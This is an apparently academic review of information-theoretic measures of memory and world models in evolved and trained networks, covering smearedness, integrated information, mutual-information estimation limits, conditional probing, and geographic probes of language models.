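Hintze and colleagues used their matrix of R values, which has an entry Rᵢⱼ for each feature i and node j, to compare how different networks spread information. They used three features: the block's size, its direction, and whether it is to the left or right of the agent. A human designer would probably give each feature its own node, so that most of the matrix would be empty. Hintze and colleagues call a representation "smeared" if it departs from this pattern, and measure smearedness with two sums. The first covers features that share a node:

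overlap within nodes = Σⱼ Σᵢ<ₖ min(Rᵢⱼ, Rₖⱼ)

For each node, this compares every pair of features and adds up the smaller value of each pair. In their example, a node carries 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size. The three smaller values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the node contributes 0.7. The second sum covers nodes that share a feature:

overlap within features = Σᵢ Σⱼ<ₖ min(Rᵢⱼ, Rᵢₖ)

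Neither sum is adjusted for the total amount of information. If every entry in the matrix doubled, the smearedness would also double, even though the pattern had not changed.

Hintze and colleagues evolved 400 populations of each of three types of network: Markov Brains, recurrent neural networks (RNNs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM is a recurrent network with extra components that control what it stores and discards. Perfect agents evolved in 154 of the Markov Brain populations, 130 of the RNN populations and 64 of the LSTM populations. The comparison of smearedness used only these agents.

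Markov Brains had the least smeared representations and RNNs the most, on both measures. In Markov Brains, specific nodes began to carry information about the block's direction early in evolution, while in RNNs almost every node carried some. Hintze and colleagues attribute the difference to the wiring. A mutation in a Markov Brain affects only the nodes connected to one gate, whereas nearly everything in an RNN or LSTM is connected to everything else.

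Hintze and colleagues also tested how well the agents coped when sensors sometimes gave random readings. Markov Brains coped best, followed by LSTMs and then RNNs, and the researchers concluded that smeared representations make networks more vulnerable to noise. However, they fitted the line showing this relationship to the averages of the three types, so it rests on only three points. If smearedness and robustness were unrelated, the three types would still fall in this order one time in six. Markov Brains also have binary nodes, logic gates and sparse wiring, unlike the other two types, and any of these could make them robust. A better test would compare networks of the same type that differ in smearedness.

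Kirkpatrick's experiments give little reason to minimize smearedness. Agents evolved less successfully with a bonus for either low or high smearedness than with no bonus, and the best agents in the grid search had intermediate smearedness.

### Fragmented and encrypted information

Smearedness misses information that only several nodes together reveal, whereas Bohm and colleagues search through combinations of nodes. They define the fragmentation of a feature Y as the number of nodes in the smallest set X that satisfies

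I(X;Y) ≥ θH(Y)

Here θ is the share of the uncertainty about Y that the set must remove. With θ = 1, the set must predict Y perfectly. If one node is enough, the fragmentation is 1. The search starts with single nodes, then tries pairs and larger sets, so it can stop as soon as it finds a set that meets this threshold.

Smearedness and fragmentation can differ greatly. In the table, two nodes carry information about a block's size and direction. The four kinds of block are equally common, and the current sensors reveal neither feature.

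| What the two nodes contain | Overlap within nodes | Overlap within features | Nodes needed to determine size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contains size, the other direction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both contain size | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One is on only for large blocks moving right, the other is off only for small blocks moving left | 0.62 | 0.62 | Even both are not enough |
| One contains a random bit, the other shows whether this bit matches the size | 0 | 0 | 2 |

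A backup copy of the size counts as smearing, although it might well protect the agent from noise. The encrypted version in the last row has no measurable smearedness.

Bohm and colleagues found such encryption in their delay task, which required Markov Brains to repeat each bit after one, three, five, seven and eight steps. Networks that performed the task perfectly evolved in 100 of 250 runs. In two of four example networks, a single memory node predicts each output. In the third, predicting one output requires a pair of nodes that works like a one-time pad, and in the fourth, predicting one output requires three nodes. All four behave identically, so one cannot tell from their behaviour how they store the information.

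Fragmentation as defined here uses plain mutual information, without conditioning on the current sensors. This makes little difference in the delay task, where each new input is a random bit that reveals nothing about earlier ones. In block catching, excluding copied sensor readings would require the conditional version. Encryption would also be a problem for anyone who examined only some of a network's nodes, since leaving out one node of a pair could hide everything the pair encodes.

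### Integrated information

Other researchers have measured how strongly the parts of an evolved network depend on each other. They use Φ (phi), a quantity from integrated information theory, which its proponents regard as a theory of consciousness. The calculation first works out how the network's present state limits its possible past and future states. It then finds the division of the network that loses the least of this cause-and-effect structure, and Φ is the amount lost. Φ does not depend on the environment, so unlike R it requires no list of features.

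*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* applied this measure to small Markov Brains with two sensors, four internal nodes and two motors. The brains evolved for 60,000 generations in four versions of the block-catching task, with 50 runs per version.

| Task | Block widths to catch | Block widths to avoid | What requires memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Direction |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Direction and size |
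| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | Direction and size |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | A combination of at least three time steps |

Φ increased as the agents adapted, and the increase depended on how much sequential memory the task required. Agents with fewer or less reliable sensors or motors also evolved more integrated networks. The small number of nodes probably contributed to these results, because an agent with only four internal nodes has to reuse them in loops, whereas a larger network could record the past by passing signals along a chain.

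Φ and R measure different things. A network whose only loops run from single nodes back to themselves has a Φ of zero. But one such node can store a block's direction by repeatedly rewriting its own value, which gives the network an R of 1 bit for that feature. An agent can therefore have the memory it needs without any integration as measured by Φ.

Marstaller and colleagues saw a similar separation with a simpler measure. For a network with state X and individual nodes Xⁱ, they calculated

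I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xⁱₜ;Xⁱₜ₊₁)

Integration here is the information that the whole network carries from one step to the next, minus what its nodes carry individually. It rose during evolution in both Markov Brains and neural networks and differed only marginally between them, although R was clearly higher in Markov Brains. The researchers concluded that integration measured in this way does not indicate a capacity for memory.

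Simpler measures also have a practical advantage. Schossau and colleagues found exact calculations of Φ cumbersome for networks of 16 nodes and essentially impossible beyond 24. The number of ways to divide the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* has 458 digits.

### Evolved and gradient-trained networks

The networks in these experiments all evolved, whereas most modern neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their weights to reduce an error. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Each network computes the colour of a pixel from its position, so one can display any internal node's output as a picture. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by gradient descent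 to produce the same images.

The evolved and trained networks produced matching images, but their internal nodes looked very different. In an evolved network that draws a skull, changing one weight could alter one meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth is open. Similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in less orderly ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's disorganization "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

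R does not apply to these networks because they have no changing environment and no memory, and "representation" here has its machine-learning sense. The networks being compared also differ in more than their optimization method. Picbreeder users had no fixed target and built on whatever looked promising, while gradient descent had to reproduce a finished image. This difference may matter more than evolution itself, since the RNNs of Hintze and colleagues also evolved and still had the most smeared representations of the three types.

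## Measuring the same thing in large trained networks

Marstaller and colleagues developed R for networks with 16 nodes. A large language model has thousands of continuous activations for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads, which makes R impractical to calculate by counting. The model can also look back over its whole input, which can make R zero by definition.

### Nothing lies beyond the whole input

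Let X be everything that a network has read so far. A trained transformer computes its internal state M from X by fixed steps, so anyone who knows X can work out M exactly. This means that H(M|X) = 0. Knowing the environment state E as well cannot lower an uncertainty that is already zero, so

I(E;M|X) = H(M|X) − H(M|E,X) = 0 − 0 = 0

Adding random noise to the activations does not help. Both entropies are then positive, but they are equal because the noise is independent of E. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this does not help either, because each chosen word becomes part of X.

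R for a transformer depends on what the investigator counts as the sensor, S. If S is the whole context, all the text the network can currently read, R is zero for every feature of the world. If S is only the latest token, R can easily be positive. Suppose a model reads "The cup is in the kitchen." Its internal state at the full stop probably carries information about where the cup is, while the full stop alone carries none. But a network that only copied earlier words forward would get the same R.

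The derivation also holds for a recurrent network, but there the investigator has a good reason to count only the current input as S, because M is all the network retains of earlier inputs. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens again at any time, so the line between sensor and memory is much more arbitrary in its case.

For an evolved agent with a camera, information "beyond the sensors" is information the agent is not currently receiving from the world. A transformer can have no such information if its whole context is treated as the sensor, so a network with random weights and the most capable model both score zero. That score is therefore no evidence against a world model.

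R also misses what a network has learned in training. A language model that reads "Paris" may be able to connect the name with a latitude, but by Shannon's measure the name already determines the latitude, so H(E|X) is zero and M cannot reduce it. Entropy describes the uncertainty of an ideal observer who knows which coordinates go with every name and has unlimited time to use that knowledge. The network contributes by retrieving the latitude from the name, and measuring this contribution requires a different kind of information.

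### Why counting fails

In large networks, counting would inflate estimates of even the plain mutual information I(E;M), which involves no conditioning. The smallest model in the Llama-2 family, which Meta released in 2023, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Rounding each activation to 0 or 1 would still leave 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible patterns, so practically every record would show a new one. The estimate would then be almost at its maximum, as it is for coin-flipping nodes.

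More data would not solve this, because the true value is uninformative too. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that many deterministic networks almost always turn different inputs into different internal states, though the differences may be tiny. No information about the input is lost, so the mutual information between input and layer is infinite for continuous inputs and equal to H(X) for discrete ones. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, for example, every layer carries 12 bits about the input at every stage of training. By the same reasoning, I(E;M) equals I(E;X) in every such layer, even before training.

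Earlier studies had nevertheless reported that this information rises and falls during training. They estimated it by sorting the activations into bins, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the estimates changed with bin size. The binned estimates actually measure how tightly the network clusters its activations.

This criticism also applies to the R measured in evolved neural networks, because Marstaller and colleagues rounded the node values but the networks could use the exact ones. It does not affect the results for Markov Brains, whose nodes were already binary.

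One remedy is to add noise inside the network, which blurs the tiny differences and makes the information finite. Goldfeld and colleagues found that a little noise barely affected accuracy. A classifier of handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1, and about 2,200 at 0.5. However, the number of samples needed to estimate the information grows exponentially with the size of the layer. For one of their experiments, the theory required 4 billion samples, though 4 million were enough in practice.

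Another remedy is to build networks whose activations can take only a few values. The rounding is then part of the network, and mutual information is well defined. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) trained such networks and extended Williams and Beer's decomposition of information to whole layers. Their "representational complexity" is the average number of neurons one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the correct label. It is 1 if single neurons are enough and equals the size of the layer if one learns nothing without observing every neuron.

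In networks that classified digits and small photographs, representational complexity fell during training and from each hidden layer to the next. The label was therefore easier to read from later layers, although they cannot contain more information about it than the input does. The full calculation is feasible only for very small layers, because the decomposition has 7,579 terms for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six. For larger layers, Ehrlich and colleagues sample neurons or treat groups of them as one.

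### What estimators can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method of estimation. Suppose a method takes N samples and reports a value that the true mutual information will exceed with 99 percent confidence, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, the reported value will almost always be at most

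2 ln N + 5

This is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a million samples can guarantee at most about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The proof relies on the birthday problem, the fact that repeats become likely once a sample is about as large as the square root of the number of possible values. N samples with no repeats could come from a distribution over an astronomical number of values, or from one over only a few times N² values, whose entropy is not much more than 2 ln N. A method that has to be right in both cases therefore cannot guarantee that the entropy is any higher than in the second case.

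This limit matters for the information between a whole input and a whole layer, which can reach hundreds of bits. It matters much less for R, which is at most a few bits when E consists of a few yes-or-no features. In that case, the main problem is that small samples inflate the estimate of R.

Newer estimators train a neural network to distinguish real pairs of values from mismatched ones, instead of counting patterns. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested several of them in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. One popular method's estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size, which is 7 bits for batches of 128 samples. Another method overestimates when the true value is high. All of them gave values that were too low when the two variables had first passed through separate random networks. Standard estimators have no accepted test that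 would reveal such failures.

Abdelaleem and colleagues show that neural estimators can be reliable even for high-dimensional data if the relationship between the variables depends on only a few underlying dimensions. Their procedure repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data to check for drift, corrects for bias and flags unreliable results. On artificial data with 500 dimensions, it worked with as few as 256 samples. The relationship between a handful of features of the world and a layer might well depend on only a few dimensions too. But if the layer preserves its whole input, even a perfect estimate of I(E;M) would only describe the input.

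Others have adapted binning itself to large models. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) found ordinary binning intractable for language models with 5,120 activations per token, and introduced "soft entropy", which gives each internal state partial membership in several regions instead of putting it in one bin. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) used soft entropy to estimate the information between inputs and internal states across entire language models. However, because the networks are deterministic, these estimates probably describe how far apart a network places different inputs, as those from ordinary binning do.

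### Probes and usable information

Most researchers who study large networks use probes instead. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a chosen feature from a network's internal states and tested on examples it has not seen. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For features such as latitude, its score is usually R², the share of the feature's variance that the predictions account for. (R² is unrelated to the measure R.) A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

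Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, connect such scores with information theory. Their idea is to replace Shannon's ideal observer with one who can use only a limited family V of predictors, for example all linear ones. Each predictor f in V takes an internal state m and gives a probability f[m](e) for every environment state e. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the average surprise of the best predictor available:

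H_V(E|M) = inf over f in V of the average of log₂ [1 / f[m](e)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. H_V(E) is the same quantity for an observer who sees nothing, and the difference is the usable information:

I_V(M→E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E|M)

Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is proportional to R² times the variance of E. A high R² from a linear probe therefore shows that there is information about E that linear predictors can use.

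Usable information is never negative, and it is zero if the two variables are independent. But it isn't symmetric, since predicting M from E may be harder than predicting E from M. More importantly, computation can create usable information but not Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, though an observer who cannot break the code can use only the decrypted text.

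It is also easier to estimate. For simple families, such as linear predictors with limited weights, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error to about a tenth.

### The parity of three bits

A small example shows how a layer can add usable information to an input that already determines the answer. Let the input X be three independent fair bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each coded as 1 (on) or −1 (off). Let E be their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are on and −1 otherwise, so E = x₁x₂x₃.

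A linear probe on the raw input calculates

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−Ez)). Its surprise is log₂(1 + e^(−Ez)), which is small when z has the same sign as E. Consider the average of Ez over the eight possible inputs. The term with b averages to zero because E is 1 and −1 equally often. The term with w₁ contains Ex₁, which equals x₂x₃ because x₁² = 1, and this also averages to zero. So do the other two terms. The average of Ez is thus zero for any choice of weights.

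The surprise is a convex function of Ez (its graph curves upward), so its average is at least its value at the average of Ez. That value is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The best linear probe therefore does no better than a coin toss, and I_V(X→E) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now let a network pass the input through a layer of three units. The first is 1 if at least one bit is on, the second if at least two are on, and the third if all three are on. Each unit is otherwise 0.

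| Bits on | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | First − second + third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the units, and it is 1 exactly when an odd number of bits are on. A linear probe on this layer can therefore get arbitrarily close to perfect prediction, so I_V(M→E) = 1 bit.

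| Information about the parity, in bits | In the raw input | In the layer | In the layer, with the raw input given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon information | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Information usable by a linear probe | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The zero in the last column shows why R is useless for networks that can read their whole history. The 1 below it measures the work the layer has done.

### Conditional probing

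The entry below the zero is an example of conditional usable information, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced for the study of language models. With S for the baseline that one wants to discount, it is

I_V(M→E|S) = H_V(E|S) − H_V(E|S,M)

This is the definition of R with usable entropies in place of Shannon entropies, and the two are equal if V contains every predictor. It is the closest counterpart of R that works on large networks. Estimating it requires two probes, one trained on the baseline alone and the other on the baseline and internal state together. The estimate is the second probe's performance minus the first's.

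A more common practice is to train separate probes on S and M and compare their scores, but this can be misleading. In the block world, the current frame carries 2 bits about the block's cell and direction, and an internal direction bit carries 1. Subtracting the frame's score from the direction bit's gives −1 bit, which wrongly suggests that the direction bit adds nothing. Conditional probing gives 1 bit because its second probe receives both the frame and M, so the result measures only what M adds to the frame.

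Conditional probing can also distinguish controllers that have the same R. In the next table, E is the direction of drift and S is the current frame. Four numbers encode each frame, with a 1 for the cell the block occupies and 0 for each of the others.

| Content of M | R, in bits | Conditional information usable by a linear probe, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the current frame | 0 | 0 |
| Previous frame | 1 | 0 |
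| One bit for the direction | 1 | 1 |

The linear probe fails with the previous frame because finding the direction of drift requires comparing two frames. A block that was in cell 4 is drifting right if it is now in cell 1, and left if it is now in cell 3. A linear probe has to give "previously in cell 4" the same weight in both cases, so the two cancel out. A more flexible probe could compare the frames, and would then find 1 bit for the previous frame too.

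Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. The baseline was each model's initial word vectors, which depend only on the word and not on its context. Ordinary probing had suggested that information about parts of speech (such as noun or verb) fades in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while information derived from context persists into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) used conditional usable information to compare networks with each other.

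Like R, the conditional measure has an upper limit, which can change with the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, which requires them to infer how much the studies' true effects differ. On data unlike the training data, the gain in R² from adding the internal state to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest gain that the data allowed also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network still captured about 95 percent of the available gain. Without the limit, the drop could be mistaken for a deterioration in the network's internal state. Reporting R alongside its own limit, H(E|S), is therefore worthwhile.

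### Objections to probes

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that probing should be seen as estimating mutual information. They then noted that this leads to an awkward result. The data-processing inequality says that no calculation on X can increase its information about anything else:

I(E;M) ≤ I(E;X)

A sentence therefore always carries at least as much information about its own grammar as any layer of a network that reads it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing is not meaningful, according to Hewitt and colleagues, who conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong goal. Their answer is convincing, as the parity example shows, but it means that a layer no longer has a single number of bits, only a number for each family of probes, so a result has to state which family it used.

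The opposite worry is that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's internal states. In the parity example, a probe with its own hidden layer would succeed on the raw input. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The experimenter gives each word a random label and trains a probe to predict these labels from the internal states. The network cannot have encoded the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them, and its success on the real task is weaker evidence about what the network encodes.

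A related check replaces the trained network with a random one, because a large enough layer of random units would also make the parity of three bits readable to a linear probe. If a linear probe fails on the raw input but succeeds on a layer, this shows that the layer made the information easier to read, but not that training was responsible.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring description length, which Hewitt and colleagues explain as the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A complicated probe takes many bits to describe, so its complexity adds to the total. This makes the result less sensitive to the exact form of the probe, though the investigator still has to choose a family of probes to search.

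### When is a world model learned?

Li and colleagues build these precautions into their definition of a world model. In their scheme, observing the world produces an input X, the network computes an internal state M from X, and further calculations turn M into an output. The network contains a world model if a simple function g reads from M a simplified version of the world, such as the robot vacuum cleaner's floor plan. The simplification must also be simple, for example easy for a person to describe, because almost any network would qualify without these restrictions.

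They then add several conditions:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result as g.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function of the output does. A network trained to report the sentiment of a review, for instance, will trivially contain information about sentiment.
- It is causal if changing it changes the output in the way the model predicts, which requires an intervention.
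- It is local if all this holds only for some inputs, which they suspect is the most that one can hope for in general-purpose systems.

The layer that computes parity passes the test for being learned if "simple" means linear. It would not be emergent in a network whose task was to output parity.

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because inputs often contain more information than one would expect. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens. Suppose n numbers describe the state of a world that follows a smooth law, but an observer can measure only one quantity at each moment. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements are enough to reconstruct the full state, apart from a smooth distortion. A swinging pendulum has an angle and a speed, so five successive readings of the angle would be enough. If a network receives such a window of measurements and its layers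 mirror the whole system, the match may be due to information already in the input rather than to anything the network does.

Li and colleagues allow approximate matches because real networks are rarely perfect. "Learned" then becomes a matter of degree, and conditional probing with the raw input as the baseline is a natural way to measure that degree.

### Do language models contain maps?

The best-known test case is geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. On held-out places, R² was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. More flexible probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had "basic ingredients of a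 world model", but noted that a map does not model how the world changes.

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised an objection to their own result. If a model encoded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn the coordinates of each country and put every place at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the probe's training data. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to place an unseen country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes the geography.

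Li and colleagues doubted that this counts as a learned world model. They pointed out that simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear map. Two later studies quantified this concern using different baselines.

Garg counted short sequences of letters in the names. For places worldwide, predictors based on spelling alone reached an R² of 0.61, presumably because names in the same language look alike. The Llama-2 probes clearly did better. For places in New York City, where many names contain boroughs and numbers, spelling reached 0.33, while the published probes had scored between 0.22 and 0.36. Those probes therefore provide no evidence that the models have a map of the city.

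*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) instead used word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarize which other words a word tends to appear with. Predicting a place's location from the average vector of the words in its name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places with the same name, reached 0.79. This matched the language model Pythia-2.8B, but the smallest Llama-2 model, which is larger, scored about 0.89 on the same places. Half of its predictions were within 760 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors.

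Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word statistics behave like this. Suppose the chance that two place names occur together depends only on how common each name is and on the distance between the places:

P(i,j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

Each component of the word vectors that capture these statistics then rises and falls in a smooth wave with position. A linear probe can recover the coordinate by adding waves of different lengths to approximate a straight line. The same theory predicts that the months form a circle, and they do in both word vectors and language models. The circle remains even after removing every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

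The waves also suggest that a probe would do better not to assume that the network stores latitude or a date as a single straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits several smooth curves at once, choosing functions of place or time that a linear probe can read well. It recovered such curves from the same small Llama-2 model, for American places and for the release dates of songs, books and films.

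Barenholtz calculated that a predictor that knows only each place's country would reach an R² of about 0.96, which is better than any of the language models. A model could therefore reach a high R² without having any map within countries. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35, though this was well above the 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every set of vectors and both language models did worse than guessing the average location.

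The continent test is probably too severe. The probe has to learn how the network's own coordinates correspond to latitude and longitude, and if the network encodes position in waves, a probe fitted to four continents can fail badly on the fifth. Another of Barenholtz's results is better evidence for a map. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear method could predict from the country, and a new probe still put places within countries in order, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the word vectors could explain reduced these to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain some finer geographic information, although the original probes made little use of it, and simple word associations account for only part of it.

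Whether the map is "learned" depends on what counts as the raw input. The model's input is a name, and no simple function of the spelling comes close to the worldwide scores, so by this standard the world map counts as learned and the New York map does not. Word vectors are not part of this input. Like the language model, they are produced by training on large amounts of text. Their success shows that a crude learner can acquire much of the same geography from the same kind of text, which is a reason to doubt that the map reflects deeper understanding, but not a reason to doubt that the network learned it. Barenholtz likewise does not deny that language models have world models, and tested none of the larger Llama-2 models.

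These experiments all vary the name but keep the layout of the world the same, so the probes measure how well the internal state for a name matches one place on a fixed map. Measuring information about the layout itself would require comparing models trained on texts about worlds with different geographies.

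## Remembering the past versus modelling the world

R does not distinguish a store of past observations from a world model. For example, a security camera that saves its footage has plenty of information about things it no longer sees, but it has no model of the building because nothing in it uses the footage to work out how the building is now or what will happen next.

### A recorder with a perfect score

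A controller can reach the highest possible R by saving every frame and doing nothing else. Any other controller with the same sensors has to compute its internal state from the same frames and its own actions, and no calculation can add information about the environment. Therefore

I(E;M|S) ≤ I(E;all past frames and actions|S)

and a recorder always reaches the right-hand side.

We can learn little about organisation from this, as the following example shows. The drifting block now reverses before one step in ten. The first frame of each trial also shows the block's colour, which is red or blue with equal probability. Later frames are black and white, and the colour does not affect the movement. The table compares three controllers after eleven frames, with all values in bits.

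| Content of M | Size of M, H(M\|S) | R for the next move | R for the next move and the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten earlier frames | 6.2 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| The last move and the colour | 2 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| The last move | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The saved frames contain 1 bit for the last move, about 0.47 bits for each of the nine moves before it, and 1 bit for the colour. This is about six times as much information as the last move alone, but it predicts the next move no better. If E includes the colour, the controller that has discarded all the useless information gets the lowest score.

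### Records, state estimates, predictive states and transition models

A record of the past preserves earlier sensor states or actions in the form in which they arrived.

A state estimate is information about how the world is now. To distinguish it from a record of past frames, one can blank the camera for a varying number of steps and try to read the block's current cell from M with one simple, fixed decoder. Suppose the block never reverses. If M is only a record, it holds the old frames followed by blanks, so the decoder would have to count the blanks and move the block forward by that many cells. A controller with a state estimate has already updated the block's position, so the same decoder works after two blanks or five.

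A predictive state keeps only what matters for the future. Two histories h and h′ lead to the same predictive state if

p(future S|h, future A) = p(future S|h′, future A)

for every possible sequence of future actions. The test is to compare pairs of histories. M should be the same after two histories with the same future, and different after two whose futures differ. A state estimate that includes the block's colour fails, because red and blue blocks have identical futures but different internal states.

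A transition model is information about how the world changes. A predictive state does not include one, because the rule for predicting what comes next has to be in whatever reads the state. One can test for a transition model by giving the agent a state and an action that it has not just experienced and comparing its prediction with what actually happens. Passing the blank-camera test requires part of such a model, since the controller has to update its estimate of the block's position without camera input, but it only has to do this from the world's current state.

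### How much the hidden past matters

In some worlds the current sensors are all one needs to predict what comes next, and memory is useless. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), a study of programs that predict what a phone will display after a tap, measures how far a world is from this ideal:

I(H_t;O_{t+1}|O_t,A_t)

Here H_t is the full history of screens and actions (not an entropy), O_t is the current screen, which takes the place of S, and A_t is the action. The result is the number of bits the history adds to a prediction of the next screen. Unlike R, it describes the problem rather than the agent's solution, because it does not include M. For the reversing block it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The colour adds nothing because no later frame depends on it.

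Adding M to the conditions gives the part of this gap that the internal state leaves open:

I(H_t;O_{t+1}|O_t,M_t,A_t)

This gap is zero for all three controllers in the table, but a theorem in the same study gives a way to tell them apart. Among all internal states that leave no gap, the predictive state has the lowest entropy given the current observation. For the block, that minimum is 1 bit, and the recorder exceeds it by 5.2 bits. The theorem covers only the next observation, but the definition above extends the idea to the whole future.

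The study also built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. Within a pair, the screen and the next tap are identical but the results differ, for example because the clipboard contains different text. A program gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both results correctly. Two existing programs scored 0 percent when given only the current screen. Given the raw history, they scored between 0 and 51 percent, depending on the kind of hidden information. When a separate model first turned the history into a short description of the hidden state, their average scores rose to 79 and 81 percent.

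The history contains everything in the description, so the difference must come from how the information is organised. However, the software that passes on the description also works out how the tap will affect the hidden state, and some of the gain may come from this extra help.

### Updating a belief

Noisy sensors or random changes can make it impossible to know the state of the world for certain. The best an agent can do is to keep a belief state, a probability for each possible environment state given everything observed so far. After action a and new sensor state s′, the belief b becomes

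b′(e′) ∝ p(s′|e′) Σₑ p(e′|e,a) b(e)

The sum applies the transition rule to the old belief. The factor in front of the sum then gives more weight to states that fit the new reading, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) uses a world small enough to work through by hand, with a hidden switch that is either on or off. The agent has two actions: "hold" leaves the switch alone, and "reset" sets it by tossing a fair coin. We assume the sensor is wrong one time in ten.

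An agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 in "on", holds, and reads "on" calculates 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for "on" and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for "off". Its new belief is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. A second "on" would raise this to 0.81/0.82 = 0.988, and an "off" would return it to 0.5. If the agent resets the switch instead, the sum brings the belief back to 0.5 before the next reading.

As long as the agent holds, each "on" reading multiplies the odds by nine and each "off" reading divides them by nine, so the belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. Five "on" readings and three "off" readings can occur in 56 orders. A recorder distinguishes all 56, but the belief is 0.988 after each of them.

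### Networks trained only to predict reward

Something like belief updates can appear in a network without being programmed in. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues simulated experiments in which mice smelled an odour and received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, the drink did not arrive in 10 percent of trials. A mouse still waiting after two seconds could not tell whether the drink was late or not coming.

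The researchers trained recurrent networks with 50 units to predict future reward, and nothing in the training rewarded correct beliefs. After training, a linear readout of the units explained 61 percent of the variance in the ideal beliefs in the version without omissions, up from 38 percent before training, and 67 percent in the version with omissions, up from 41 percent.

The untrained networks score highly because their random connections preserve information about recent inputs for a while. With suitable random settings, a readout from an untrained network could predict reward almost as well as a trained network. Decoding alone is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to track the state of its world.

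Trained and untrained networks differed more clearly in how their activity changed over time. Hennig and colleagues gave each network one odour or one reward and then no further input. The ideal belief returns to "waiting for an odour" about 14 time steps after an odour, when a reward can no longer come, and 10 steps after a reward. In every trained network the effect of the odour outlasted that of the reward, which was not true of the untrained ones. This is a modest test, since it compares only which effect lasts longer.

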